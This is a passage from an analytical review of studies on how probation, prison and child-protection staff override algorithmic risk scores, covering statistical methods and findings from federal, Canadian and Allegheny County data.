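A regression detects the effect of a combination of features only if the analyst adds a term for it, and 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, chose decision trees for this reason when they studied overrides in Quebec's correctional services. But a tree doesn't estimate what difference a single feature, such as an injury, makes with everything else held constant. A slightly different sample can also produce a different tree. When two features overlap, the tree may use one and leave out the other, which then wrongly appears not to matter. A sensible compromise is to use a tree to find candidate combinations and then test them in a regression on other cases.

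Trees can also help where there is no tool to override. In *Discretionary Trees*, an earlier study of the St. Louis records, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) used them to find out how much of the caseworkers' behaviour a few simple rules could explain. The records cover 12,715 households that entered the homelessness system between 2007 and 2014. Using 34 facts about each household, the researchers trained trees of at most four levels on 70 percent of the cases and tested them on the other 30 percent.

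The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random household that received a service above a random one that did not. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The short trees reached an AUC of about 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing. Boosted trees, which combine many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, reached 0.95 and 0.94.

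The researchers then counted every placement that differed from the short trees' prediction as a use of discretion, which gave 3,065 cases among 12,546 households. Caseworkers had moved 688 households up from a predicted shelter place to transitional housing and 749 in the other direction. Both groups were less vulnerable than random groups with the same predicted placement. A separate model estimated the households' chances of becoming homeless again. By those estimates, the households moved up stood to gain more from transitional housing than a random group, and those moved down stood to lose no more than a random group.

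"Discretion" here means something looser than an override, because nobody had shown the caseworkers a recommendation. A deeper tree would predict more placements correctly and leave fewer to count as discretionary. In the 2026 study, the researchers varied the tree's depth from two to six levels, and their main estimates stayed within the original confidence intervals, which is somewhat reassuring. The boosted trees predicted so much better that many of the decisions counted as discretionary must also have followed a regular, more complicated pattern. Pokharel and colleagues also take the high AUCs as evidence that caseworkers were not arbitrary. That seems right, but the AUCs are little evidence of fairness, since caseworkers who consistently discriminated would be just as predictable.

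An agency that has a tool can apply the method directly to its overrides. If a short decision tree predicts them nearly as well as boosted trees, staff are probably following a simple unwritten rule, which managers could discuss openly or build into the tool. If neither predicts them, staff may be relying on facts missing from the log, or they may have no consistent reasons.

### Few overrides, few workers and new cases

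The invented log has 500 cases but only 56 overrides, and the number of overrides limits how much a model can estimate. By an old rule of thumb, a model needs about ten overrides per coefficient, so this log supports five or six coefficients. When overrides are few, a single decision can change an estimate substantially. For example, the cell for far cases with an injury contains one override, and the odds ratio is 2.05. The ratio would be zero if the screener had accepted the level in that case, and 4.33 if she had overridden one more.

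Downward overrides are often rarer than upward ones. In Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues' *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (2023), a study of 597 young people in Quebec's justice system, staff changed the risk level in 32.5 percent of cases, raising it in 30.3 percent and lowering it for only about 13 young people. The study links downward overrides to three areas of the assessment, including family circumstances, but with so few cases those links could easily be due to chance.

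Sometimes staff overrode all or none of the cases with a certain feature. Ordinary logistic regression then pushes that feature's coefficient towards infinity. Firth's method, a version of the regression that penalises extreme estimates, keeps it finite.

Decisions by the same worker are also correlated. Suppose ten screeners handled 50 of the 500 cases each, and the correlation between two decisions by the same screener is 0.05. For a feature that belongs to the screener, such as her years of experience, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 500 cases provide about as much information as 145 independent ones. The loss of precision is smaller for a feature like an injury, which varies within each screener's caseload. Researchers usually correct for this correlation by clustering the standard errors by worker, but the correction is unreliable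 with as few as ten workers.

The analyst can estimate a separate worker effect u for each worker, which accounts for all stable differences between workers but drops those who never override from the estimation. Or she can treat the effects as random draws from a normal distribution, which keeps every worker but assumes that workers inclined to override don't receive systematically different cases.

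Finally, a model should predict overrides in cases that were not used to fit it, because a flexible model can fit accidents of the data that will not recur. Plain accuracy is a poor test, because a model that predicts "accepted" every time is right in 88.8 percent of the invented cases. The AUC avoids this problem. Relatives should stay on the same side of the split. If one child is in the training data and her brother is in the test data, the model has already been fitted to information about the family. Testing on the most recent six months is harder still, and closer to how a manager would use the results.

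### Evidence of cause

Even a model that passes these tests only describes which cases staff override. To find out what causes their decisions, an analyst needs something that varies for reasons unrelated to the case. In an agency's records, this is usually the level or score that workers saw, or the worker who received the case. The analyst can use this variation to estimate how much a tool or a worker changes decisions, but not to show that a case feature such as an injury causes overrides. To test that, researchers would have to give workers invented case files that differ only in the injury.

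If the high level begins at 16, cases just above and just below that cut-off carry almost the same risk but get different recommendations, so a jump in decisions there is probably an effect of the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that judges' release rate in one large American city fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off and that nobody changes scores to move cases across it. Staff violate the second assumption when they add a point to get a family into the high level, as in the invented questionnaire with a cluster at 5.

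The assumption that only the recommendation changes at a cutoff fails more often than one might expect. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where a checklist gave each defendant 0 to 24 points and judges heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14 points. The label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, so a jump in judges' decisions there could come from the label as well as the recommendation.

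Albright therefore subtracted the jump in lenient decisions at the cut-off before the law from the jump after it. If the jump had been 10 percentage points before and 22 after, the recommendation would account for 12. This assumes that the effect of the label would have stayed the same without the law. She found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50 percent among cases near the cut-off, although the judges had learned nothing new about the risk.

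The comparison also needs many cases close to the cut-off. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, looked for jumps at four cut-offs in a child protection tool whose display changes colour with the risk category. They had to include cases up to 0.10 on either side of each cut-off on the model's probability scale, although two of the categories were only 0.15 wide. At most cut-offs they found no effect. Teams sent more referrals for investigation where "high" became "very high", but fewer where "very low" became "low", which is hard to explain and may be chance.

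The main comparison is between morning and afternoon screening sessions. The county, in the western United States, introduced the score in December 2021, and a technical limitation meant that screening teams could display it in the morning but not in the afternoon. Teams did not have to look at the score. The comparison should still include every morning session, because comparing teams that looked with teams that didn't would mix the effect of the score with the effect of whatever made them look.

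This design assumes that the difference between morning and afternoon decisions would otherwise have stayed the same after the launch. After the launch, morning teams sent on 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, with an average score of 11 in both groups. The researchers could not check whether this gap already existed, because the time stamps were too unreliable to label earlier sessions as morning or afternoon. After adjusting for supervisors and case features, they found no clear overall effect, but they did find that teams sent on a smaller share of lower-risk referrals. These results depend heavily on the adjustments, which would be unnecessary if an agency showed the score for a random half of referrals.

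Errors in the score can serve the same purpose, as with the display fault in Allegheny County. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used miscalculated sentencing recommendations and found that the mistakes changed the sentences. The errors must be unrelated to anything else that affects the decision, so a fault that occurred mostly for families with complicated histories could not be used.

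When cases are assigned to workers almost at random, an analyst can estimate how much overriding depends on the worker. If two screeners on the same shift take calls in the order they arrive, and one overrides 5 percent of levels and the other 20 percent, the gap must come from the screeners once there are enough calls to rule out chance. This assumes that nobody steers cases, for example by giving the difficult ones to the most experienced person. The analyst can partly test this assumption by checking whether workers on the same shift received similar cases, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail judges.

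Random assignment of workers does not make their overrides random, however. Assamidanov and Powell say that Georgia assigned parole officers to parolees at random, and they report a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower among parolees whom officers moved to stricter supervision. But their regression compares these parolees with those whose level was left alone, and officers chose whom to move. They argue that officers picked riskier people, so the true benefit should be larger than they estimate. There is reason to doubt this, because the parolees under stricter supervision were slightly older and had fewer earlier arrests for drug and property offences, which would usually point to fewer rearrests.

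One could use the random assignment to compare all the parolees of officers who often raise the level with all the parolees of officers who seldom do. This would require one to also assume that the two groups of officers do not differ in any other way that affects rearrest. That is doubtful in Georgia, where the officer who sets the level also supervises the parolee, because officers who often raise the level may be strict in other ways too.

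## Which cases probation and prison staff override

US federal probation officers supervise people released from federal prison or sentenced to probation. They score each person on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 predictors covering criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes to supervision. Scores range from 0 to 18, with 0 to 5 classed as low risk, 6 to 9 as low/moderate, 10 to 12 as moderate and 13 or more as high. The risk level guides how closely the officer supervises the person, so an override can mean more visits, phone calls to employers and treatment.

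*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, a 2016 article by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, describes the rules for overrides in the federal courts' policy guide. Under the guide, overrides should be fairly rare. Officers may make a policy override for four kinds of people: those classed as sex offenders, and people with a pattern of persistent violence, signs of severe mental illness, or a long criminal record at a young age. Any other override is discretionary, and the officer must justify it in writing. A supervisor must review and approve both kinds.

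The guide recommended that officers start sex offenders at the high level while assessing how dangerous each person was, then move down those who did not belong there. Many of these overrides should therefore have been temporary. The federal studies use each person's first assessment, so they include the move up but not any later move down.

### Whom officers moved, and how far

The 2016 study covers 58,524 first assessments made in all 94 federal districts between August 2012 and December 2013. Officers overrode 9.4 percent of them. The last two columns of the table give the share of people arrested again within a year, excluding arrests for breaking the terms of supervision.

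| Tool's level | Assessments | Overridden | New arrest, level left alone | New arrest, moved to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,439 | 12.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 23,599 | 8.5% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 11,130 | 8.4% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 3,356 | 0.2% | 32.0% | – |

Officers could move the 3,356 high-risk cases only downward, and they did so in six. About 2 percent of all overrides were downward. Officers raised 9.8 percent of the people who started below high risk and lowered about 0.2 percent of those who started above low risk.

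When staff overrode a low risk level, half the time they moved the person straight to the high level, skipping the two levels in between. Overrides doubled the share of people at the high level, from 5.7 to 11.4 percent.

Sex offences account for many of these overrides. Officers overrode the risk level of 77 percent of people whose current conviction was for a sex offence, compared with 12 percent for firearms offences, 11 percent for violence and 5 percent for drugs. Over 80 percent of the low-risk people who received a policy override for a sex offence moved to high risk. Discretionary overrides made smaller changes, and three-quarters of the low-risk people who received one moved up a single level.

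The sex-offence policy also applies to some people whose current conviction is for something else, presumably because they have an older sex offence on their record. Officers made 2,717 overrides under the policy, but only about 1,720 people with a current sex-offence conviction had a policy override of any kind, so at least 990 of the sex-offence overrides involved people currently convicted of another offence. To an analyst who adjusted only for the current conviction, a large group of overrides for people convicted of violence or obstruction would seem unexplained.

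### The reasons officers gave

Officers recorded 3,121 overrides as discretionary. Cohen and colleagues used text-mining software to sort the written justifications and found that 45 percent gave policy reasons, such as a sex offence or serious mental illness. They reclassified these as policy overrides, which reduced the discretionary share of all overrides from 57 percent to 31 percent. An analyst using the original labels would have greatly overstated how often officers relied on their own judgment.

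For the remaining discretionary overrides, officers most often cited substance abuse (35 percent of cases), followed by failure to comply with supervision (17 percent). They cited employment problems in 12 percent and criminal history in 11 percent. The PCRA already scores all four. Officers also cited location monitoring, usually an electronic tag, in 13 percent of cases and unpaid financial penalties in 10 percent. Both add to an officer's workload whether or not the person is likely to reoffend, and the researchers suspect that workload prompted many of these overrides.

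Assamidanov and Powell found a similar pattern among people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Officers were more likely to raise the supervision level of people who had to wear a monitor, pay restitution or stay away from a victim. Unlike federal officers, they also often lowered levels, and more than two in five of their overrides near the cut-offs were downward. Letting officers override a risk level therefore doesn't inevitably produce the federal imbalance.

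*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), a larger federal study, covers 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017, which includes the earlier study's period. Officers overrode 10.6 percent of the levels. Over half of the reasons for discretionary overrides again involved things the PCRA measures. The researchers call this double-counting, because a drug problem, for example, first raises the score and then raises the level.

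In some cases, officers probably had grounds for overriding the tool. Their notes described long addictions to several drugs and people who had not sought treatment. The tool scores drug problems in only a few points, so it can't capture such differences. The researchers suggest that officers thought it gave these problems too little weight. Whether the officers were right depends on what happened to the people whose risk levels they changed.

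Another 36 percent of the discretionary overrides had reasons that belonged in the policy group. Officers often wrote long accounts of a person's mental illness when they could have ticked a box. The researchers guess that officers felt a box restricted their professional judgment. The researchers left these cases in the discretionary group, which is one reason discretionary overrides appear more common in this study than in the 2016 article.

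### New arrests after an override

In the 2016 study, people whom officers moved to a higher risk level had new arrests at about the same rate as others who started at the same level, which suggests that the officers had not spotted danger the tool missed. Among people the tool rated low-risk, 4.2 percent of those whom officers moved to high had a new arrest within a year, compared with 4.0 percent of those they left at low. The rate was 32 percent among people the tool itself rated high. For violence, the arrest rate was 0.6 percent in both low-risk groups and 8.7 percent in the high-risk one.

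Because officers moved so many low-risk people up, the high level became much less informative. About half of the people they supervised as high risk had reached that level through an override. Combining the published figures gives a new-arrest rate, after overrides, of about 22 percent for everyone at the high level and about 20 percent for everyone at the moderate level. Among people whose level officers did not change, the rates were 32 percent at the high level and 21 percent at the moderate level.

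The figures for downward overrides are too small to support a conclusion. Officers moved 20 people from moderate to low/moderate, and two of them had a new arrest.

The 2020 study followed people for two years and used the AUC to measure how well their risk levels, before and after overrides, predicted new arrests.

| Type of override | People | AUC of tool's level | AUC of final level |
|---|---|---|---|
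| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

These AUCs cover only people with an override, about a tenth of the total, so the loss across the whole caseload would be much smaller. They also measure only how well the levels rank people by risk, not the officers' judgment as a whole. If officers had moved everyone up one level, the ranking and the AUC would have stayed the same. The AUC fell because officers moved some people further than others, and the people they moved furthest were not correspondingly riskier. In the sex-offence cases, 93 percent of people ended up at the high level, so the level barely distinguished those likelier to be arrested from the rest. Most discretionary overrides moved people by one level, and the AUC for that group fell much less.

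To test whether officers chose the right people to move to a different risk level, an analyst has to compare them with similar people who were not moved. The 2020 study matched 25,180 people who had an override with the same number who did not. The two groups were similar in age, race, sex, district and scores on each part of the PCRA. Cohen and colleagues report that the odds of a new arrest in the override group were 0.43 times those in the comparison group.

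The regression compares people at the same final level, so people whom officers moved from low to high are compared with people who originally scored high and naturally have the greater risk. The odds ratio confirms that the high level meant something different for people who reached it through an override. It does not show that they were safer than others with the same score, or that officers singled out unusually safe people for stricter supervision.

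The published coefficients imply that about 6 percent of the matched people whom officers left at low were rearrested within two years, along with about 18 percent of those left at low/moderate and 29 percent of those left at moderate. Among people with an override, the rates for the same starting levels were 7.0, 18.7 and 27.9 percent. Officers therefore seem to have moved people who were about as likely to be rearrested as those they left alone, which agrees with the 2016 results.

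### Could closer supervision explain the low arrest rates?

Officers supervised these people more closely. In the 2016 study, people whom officers moved from low risk to high had 3.1 contacts a month, including conversations with relatives, employers and others who knew them. Those who stayed at low had 1.1, and people who scored high had 3.3. The probation office paid for treatment for 55 percent of low-risk people with an override and 10 percent of those without one. Perhaps the officers recognised a real danger and prevented it. Frechette and Lussier warn that a successful intervention would then look like a bad prediction.

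The 2020 study's reply to this argument doesn't work. The reply is that 15.0 percent of people with an override had a new arrest, whether they are grouped by their original or their final level. The two figures must match, however much supervision helped, because they count the same arrests among the same people.

A better reason to doubt that supervision explains the low arrest rate is how large its effect would have to be. If the low-risk people whom officers moved to high really belonged at that level, supervision must have cut their arrest rate from about 32 percent to 4. People who scored high had about as many supervision contacts, and 32 percent of them still had a new arrest. Assamidanov and Powell's estimate for stricter parole supervision in Georgia is a reduction of 5 to 8 percentage points, and even that may be too high. Supervision would also have had to lower the arrest rate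 of people moved up from each of the three lower levels to almost exactly the rate of those who stayed at that level.

A smaller effect is harder to rule out. Suppose 6 percent of the low-risk people officers moved up would have been arrested again under ordinary supervision, and closer supervision reduced this to 4.2 percent. The officers would then have noticed a real difference but greatly exaggerated it. Testing this would require comparing people with similar risks but different amounts of supervision, which an ordinary decision log rarely allows.

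The federal courts have since changed the policy on sex offences. Officers had defended automatically moving people convicted of these offences to high by arguing that a general tool might not work for them and that it was better to err on the side of caution. Later research found that the PCRA does predict their general and violent reoffending, and that many of them have fewer new arrests than the supervised population as a whole. By 2020 the rules required officers to complete a thorough background investigation before assigning a supervision level. The 77 percent override rate dates from 2012 and 2013, so it may be well above the current rate.

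### The gap between white and Black people

In the 2016 study, officers overrode the risk levels of 11.1 percent of white people and 6.4 percent of Black people. Nearly all overrides raised the level, so white people were more likely to get stricter supervision than their scores indicated. This could be read as harshness towards white people, or as a sign that officers thought the tool already rated Black people high enough.

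Most of the gap comes from policy overrides, which officers made for 8.0 percent of white people and 3.6 percent of Black people. The discretionary rates were close, at 3.1 and 2.8 percent. Most policy overrides are for sex offences. In the 2020 study, non-Hispanic white people and Black people each made up 35 percent of everyone assessed, but non-Hispanic white people made up 68 percent of those with a sex-offence policy override and Black people made up 14 percent.

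Differences in offence type could produce a racial gap in override rates even if officers treat both groups the same. Suppose officers override 75 percent of sex-offence cases and 5 percent of all others, whatever the person's race. If 9 percent of white people and 2 percent of Black people have a sex offence on their record, the override rates will be 11.3 percent for white people and 6.4 percent for Black people. These rates are close to the real ones.

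The example doesn't prove that real officers did so, because the 2016 article gives override rates by offence and by race separately, not for the two combined. The similar discretionary rates don't show whether they did, either. Officers override low-risk people most often, so if one group has more of its people at the low level, equal treatment would give that group a higher discretionary rate. An analyst would have to compare white and Black people with the same kind of offence, past and present, and the same initial level.

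### Ontario and Quebec

Corrections staff in these two Canadian provinces have used versions of the Level of Service inventory. The version in the Quebec studies, the LS/CMI, adds up 43 items on areas such as criminal history, work, family, friends and drugs. Scores of 0 to 4 are very low risk, 5 to 10 low, 11 to 19 moderate, 20 to 29 high and 30 or more very high. Under the manual, staff can lower a person's risk by one level at most but can raise it by any number of levels.

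Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied 40,539 people in Ontario for *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. The Quebec samples come from Frechette and Lussier's decision-tree study and from Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018). Cohen and colleagues give Guay and Parent's figures in their 2020 review.

| Service | People | Overridden | Share of overrides upward |
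|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, 2012–2013 | 58,524 | 9.4% | 98% |
| Ontario, published 2021 | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% |
| Quebec, 2008–2011 | 15,744 | 4.1% | 76% |
| Quebec, published 2018 | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |

Staff in Ontario, like those in the federal system, overrode risk levels more often for people convicted of sex offences. A 2012 study, also in the 2020 review, found that they did so for 35.1 percent of 1,905 such people and 15.1 percent of 24,245 others. In that study, the final levels predicted reoffending less well than the initial ones, and Orton and colleagues found the same in general.

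*An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), the master's thesis from which the 2021 article grew, found a partial exception when it looked separately at different kinds of reoffending. Among people with violent or sexual offences, the initial levels were significantly better at predicting general, violent and non-violent reoffending. The final levels were slightly better at predicting sexual reoffending, but the difference was not statistically significant.

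When staff raise the level of someone with a sex offence, they are probably thinking of sexual reoffending. A general tool estimates the chance of any new offence, and a person can be unlikely to offend again but likely to do serious harm if he does. The federal studies count any new arrest, so they can't show whether officers were good at identifying such people. The thesis can't show this either, because only 3.3 percent of its sample had committed sexual offences, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect.

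The larger Quebec study shows most clearly which combinations of features lead to an override. It covers assessments made at the start of the sentence for people serving less than two years in custody or at least six months in the community. Frechette and Lussier fitted a decision tree to 130 items from the assessment form and to facts about the person and the sentence, and limited it to three splits in a row.

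The tree first split people by whether they scored 10 or less. Staff overrode 12.6 percent of these low scorers and 2.3 percent of everyone else. The tree then split the low scorers by whether their current conviction was for a violent or sexual crime. Staff overrode 29.8 percent of those with such a conviction, and 54.1 percent of those who also seemed intimidating or controlling. Every override in this last group raised the risk level. The published rates imply that low scorers with a current violent or sexual conviction were about 5 percent of the sample but received about a third of the overrides.

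Other combinations had weaker effects. Staff overrode the levels of 6.3 percent of low scorers with other kinds of conviction, and did so more often when they thought the person denied or played down the offence. The override rate was 3.6 percent for people who scored 11 to 22, but those who had also engaged in inappropriate sexual activities were about twice as likely as the average person in the sample to have their level raised. For people who scored above 22, the rate was only 1.2 percent, and no third feature made a difference. The tree's AUC was 0.77, so these few features separated people with an override from those without one fairly well.

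Staff overrode the risk levels of 6.5 percent of people with regular work and 1.9 percent of those who were often unemployed. They also overrode the levels of people who had finished secondary school about twice as often as the levels of those who had not. Most of these overrides were upward. The likely reason is that people with jobs and diplomas get lower scores, and low scorers are the people whose levels staff raise. It is unlikely that having a job made staff more worried.

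People whom staff moved up were on average 3.2 points below the next level up, while those whom they moved down were 6.1 points below it. Some of this difference would appear even if staff paid no attention to the cut-offs, because most upward overrides involve low scorers and the lower levels are narrower. Someone at the low level is never more than 6 points from moderate, whereas someone at the high level can be 10 points from very high. The difference could also mean that staff are readier to raise someone who is almost at the next level.

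Frechette and Lussier conclude that staff use overrides more to manage risk than to correct a prediction. A practitioner may accept that a man with a conviction for domestic violence is unlikely to offend again and still want him under close watch. They also mention that "dread" events, which are frightening but rare, get more weight than their probability justifies. They can't distinguish between these explanations because their data don't cover the practitioners' reasoning or later offences.

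In Guay and Parent's smaller sample, by contrast, staff lowered the level more often than they raised it (144 cases against 93), although they used the same tool in the same province. That sample consisted of people on probation or released from custody, but this alone doesn't explain the difference, since most people in the larger study were also serving sentences in the community. For the people with overrides, the final levels again had a lower AUC than the original ones, so the more lenient overrides didn't appear to improve prediction.

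*Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* (2025) applied a machine-learning method called a random forest to all 45,535 LS/CMI assessments in Quebec from 2008 to 2015. It aimed to find out which people the usual method of adding up items puts in the wrong risk level, and especially how this differs by age and gender. An analyst could compare those people with the ones whose levels staff changed. If staff were correcting the tool's mistakes, the two groups should overlap far more than they would by chance.

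### Young people

Override rates vary more among young people than among adults. Frechette and Lussier report rates of 7.0 to 58.7 percent in studies of young people and 6.5 to 16.5 percent in earlier studies of adults. Parent and colleagues, who examined overrides of the youth version of the Level of Service inventory, cite earlier studies in which overrides reduced the tool's predictive value.

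Staff also overrode risk levels more often for sexual offences in 2016 research on Canadian youths, described in the 2020 federal study's review. They overrode the levels of 74 percent of 204 young people with sexual offences and 41.6 percent of 184 with other offences. Every override raised the risk level. The final levels were worse than the original ones at predicting violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending, whereas the Ontario thesis had found a possible advantage for sexual reoffending.

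In Ohio, a 2015 study of 11,008 young people found that staff overrode the tool's risk level in only 7 percent of cases. The final levels were slightly worse at predicting reoffending than the tool's original levels, but the difference could have been due to chance. Override rates varied between counties, although they all used the same tool, so the variation must come from the young people, the staff or the way each county ran its service.

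## Which cases child protection workers override

Federal probation officers mostly raised risk levels because of something already on a person's record, such as a sex offence. A child protection screener also has new evidence from someone who has just reported a concern about a child. The tools in this section compute their scores mainly from old records, so the screener usually knows something about the case that the score leaves out.

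### Old records and a new allegation

The tool in Douglas County, Colorado, uses 460 facts from child welfare and public benefits records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It uses nothing from the report that the screening team is discussing. The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied has a similar tool, also with 460 inputs, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. Screening teams there have to decide whether a child is at imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect. That decision depends heavily on the allegation, which the tool does not use. According to the American think tank FREOPP, many other tools use details from the caller as well as records.

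Two invented reports show how the gap leads to disagreement. In one, a nurse says that a new mother was too drunk to hold her baby. The family has no record, so the score is 2 out of 20. In the other, a neighbour complains that a ten-year-old plays outside after dark. The family has 19 earlier reports, all closed, and the score is 19. A screener who investigates the first report and closes the second overrides the score both times, though she may think both scores summarize the records accurately.

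Also, the screener has to decide whether someone should visit the family now, whereas the tool predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. At the time of the Douglas County research, a child with the highest score, 20, had a 35 percent chance of removal in that period, and children scoring below 9 had a chance of less than 5 percent.

In Allegheny County, an early study by Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) compared the influence of the allegation and the records on screeners' decisions. Screeners rated each case's risk and the threat to the child's safety from 1 to 3, then multiplied the two ratings. Their decisions followed this product more closely than the tool's score, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. This suggests that the allegation influenced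 screeners more than the records did. But a screener who has already decided may choose ratings to match, so the comparison probably overstates how much her ratings influenced the decision.

Some of these disagreements aren't strictly overrides. A score of 12 in Douglas County comes with no recommended action, so a team can't override it. In Allegheny in 2016 and 2017, the tool recommended an investigation only for referrals with a placement score (the predicted risk of removal from home) of 18 or more, which it flagged as "mandatory". For other referrals, researchers have to look at how the share investigated changes with the score.

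### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some time after the tool's launch, Allegheny County discovered that a technical fault had distorted the scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Showing screeners wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, so the fault was a rare chance to find out whether they would notice the errors.

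Wrong scores were common, though most of the errors were small. In a 2022 revision of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues tabulate 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and correct in 22 percent.

Before looking at the errors, the researchers checked that screeners used the tool at all. After the launch, screeners sent 77 percent of referrals whose correct score was high enough for a flag to investigation, up from 65 percent before. For other referrals, the share fell from 61 to 49 percent. The county investigates about as many families as its resources allow, so investigating more high-scoring referrals means investigating fewer of the others.

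The first version of the study, from 2020, groups referrals by the score on the screen. Among referrals displaying 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose displayed score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. If they had relied on the display alone, they would have treated referrals displaying 13 the same whether the correct score was 8, 13 or 18. Screeners also investigated about 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores but very few of those with the lowest correct scores.

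Investigators' later decisions suggest that many of these upward departures had good grounds. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Investigators in Allegheny don't see the score, so they weren't simply following it. However, these figures cover only the families whom screeners chose to investigate, not those they turned away.

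Screeners could notice a wrong score because they had heard the allegation and could open the county's records to find history that the calculation had missed. Many had also learned to screen before the tool existed. That experience may matter, since *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less-experienced screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely. The tool displayed a score without an explanation, and the researchers are unsure whether one would have helped. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

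Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these referrals about as often as others with the same displayed score, even though the correct score was lower. One possible reason is that finding a forgotten report in a database is easier than noticing that nothing supports a high score. Screeners may also have been less willing to risk closing a report on a child in danger.

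The evidence is strongest that screeners can make up for data the tool lost through a database fault. This study treats the tool's own score, computed from better data, as the correct one, so it does not show that screeners can improve on a tool that is working properly.

### Comparing cases with the same correct score

The 2022 version reverses the comparison. It uses a regression to compare referrals with the same correct score but different displayed scores, adjusting for the screener, the month and the type of allegation. Suppose two referrals both have a correct score of 16, but one is displayed as 16 and the other as 11. Screeners who followed the displayed score would be less likely to investigate the second, while screeners who recognised and discounted the error would be equally likely to investigate either.

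The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct (a coefficient of 0.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.64). Workers recognizing the error can't explain this, because that would only make the odds equal. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the difference to the errors not being random. They could partly predict the errors from facts about the case, so the affected families may have been in more danger than others with the same correct score. Consistent with this, investigated families whose score was too low had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

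The study therefore shows that screeners did not follow the display blindly, but it can't show how accurately they corrected it. The adults' recorded roles could also change after the call, so the recalculation sometimes used later information. If an investigation led to changes that raised the recalculated score, the original score would look too low and the screener would seem to have known better. The researchers think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

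When scores were too high, the odds of an investigation were about 1.2 times the odds when scores were correct. This could be a small amount of automation bias. But the investigated families were no less likely to receive services than comparable families with correct scores, so the extra investigations may have been justified.

### Wrong flags

The fault also affected the mandatory flags, which required screeners to get a supervisor's approval before closing a referral. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a flag, 1,958 (69 percent) appeared without one. Screeners investigated these about as often as correctly flagged referrals. In the 2020 version, this was true even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

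Only 41 referrals were wrongly flagged, and the two versions of the study seem inconsistent about them. In the first, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that screeners investigated 57 percent of these referrals, compared with 66 percent of all flagged referrals, and take the lower rate as a sign that screeners recognised the mistakes. In the second, they say the wrong flags may have led screeners to investigate too often.

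The two readings are compatible because they are based on different comparisons. Screeners could investigate wrongly flagged referrals less often than rightly flagged ones, but still more often than similar referrals with no flag. In the regression, a wrong flag together with a score that was too high was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation. These families were also less likely to receive services afterwards, as one would expect if some of the investigations were unnecessary.

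This is weak evidence because it comes from only 41 referrals. The p-value for the higher odds of investigation is 0.02, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01, and any percentage based on so few cases has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Even if the effect is real, it may not be automation bias, since a screener who doubts the flag may investigate to avoid asking for approval.

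### What caseworkers said in Douglas County

Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, covering 207 reports. The transcripts give some evidence of what screeners were thinking, which the Allegheny decision logs don't record. Screening teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, reading the family's history and the new allegation before discussing what to do. Only some teams had access to the score, and they were supposed to open it after reaching a first view.

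When the score matched their view, caseworkers acknowledged it and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision. This looks like selective adherence, although teams that have already decided have little reason to examine a score that matches their decision.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were later removed from home. Teams could have set a percentage above which they would investigate, but none did. The predicted percentages differ only moderately in the middle of the scale, so caseworkers would not have learned much more from a 12 than from a 9.

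Allegheny has since set default decisions for high and low scores. According to the county's 2024 summary, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16. The default is to close the report if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. In both cases the screener sees the name of the rule instead of the score, and supervisors regularly override the defaults. For reports that meet neither rule, the screener sees a score and there is no default.

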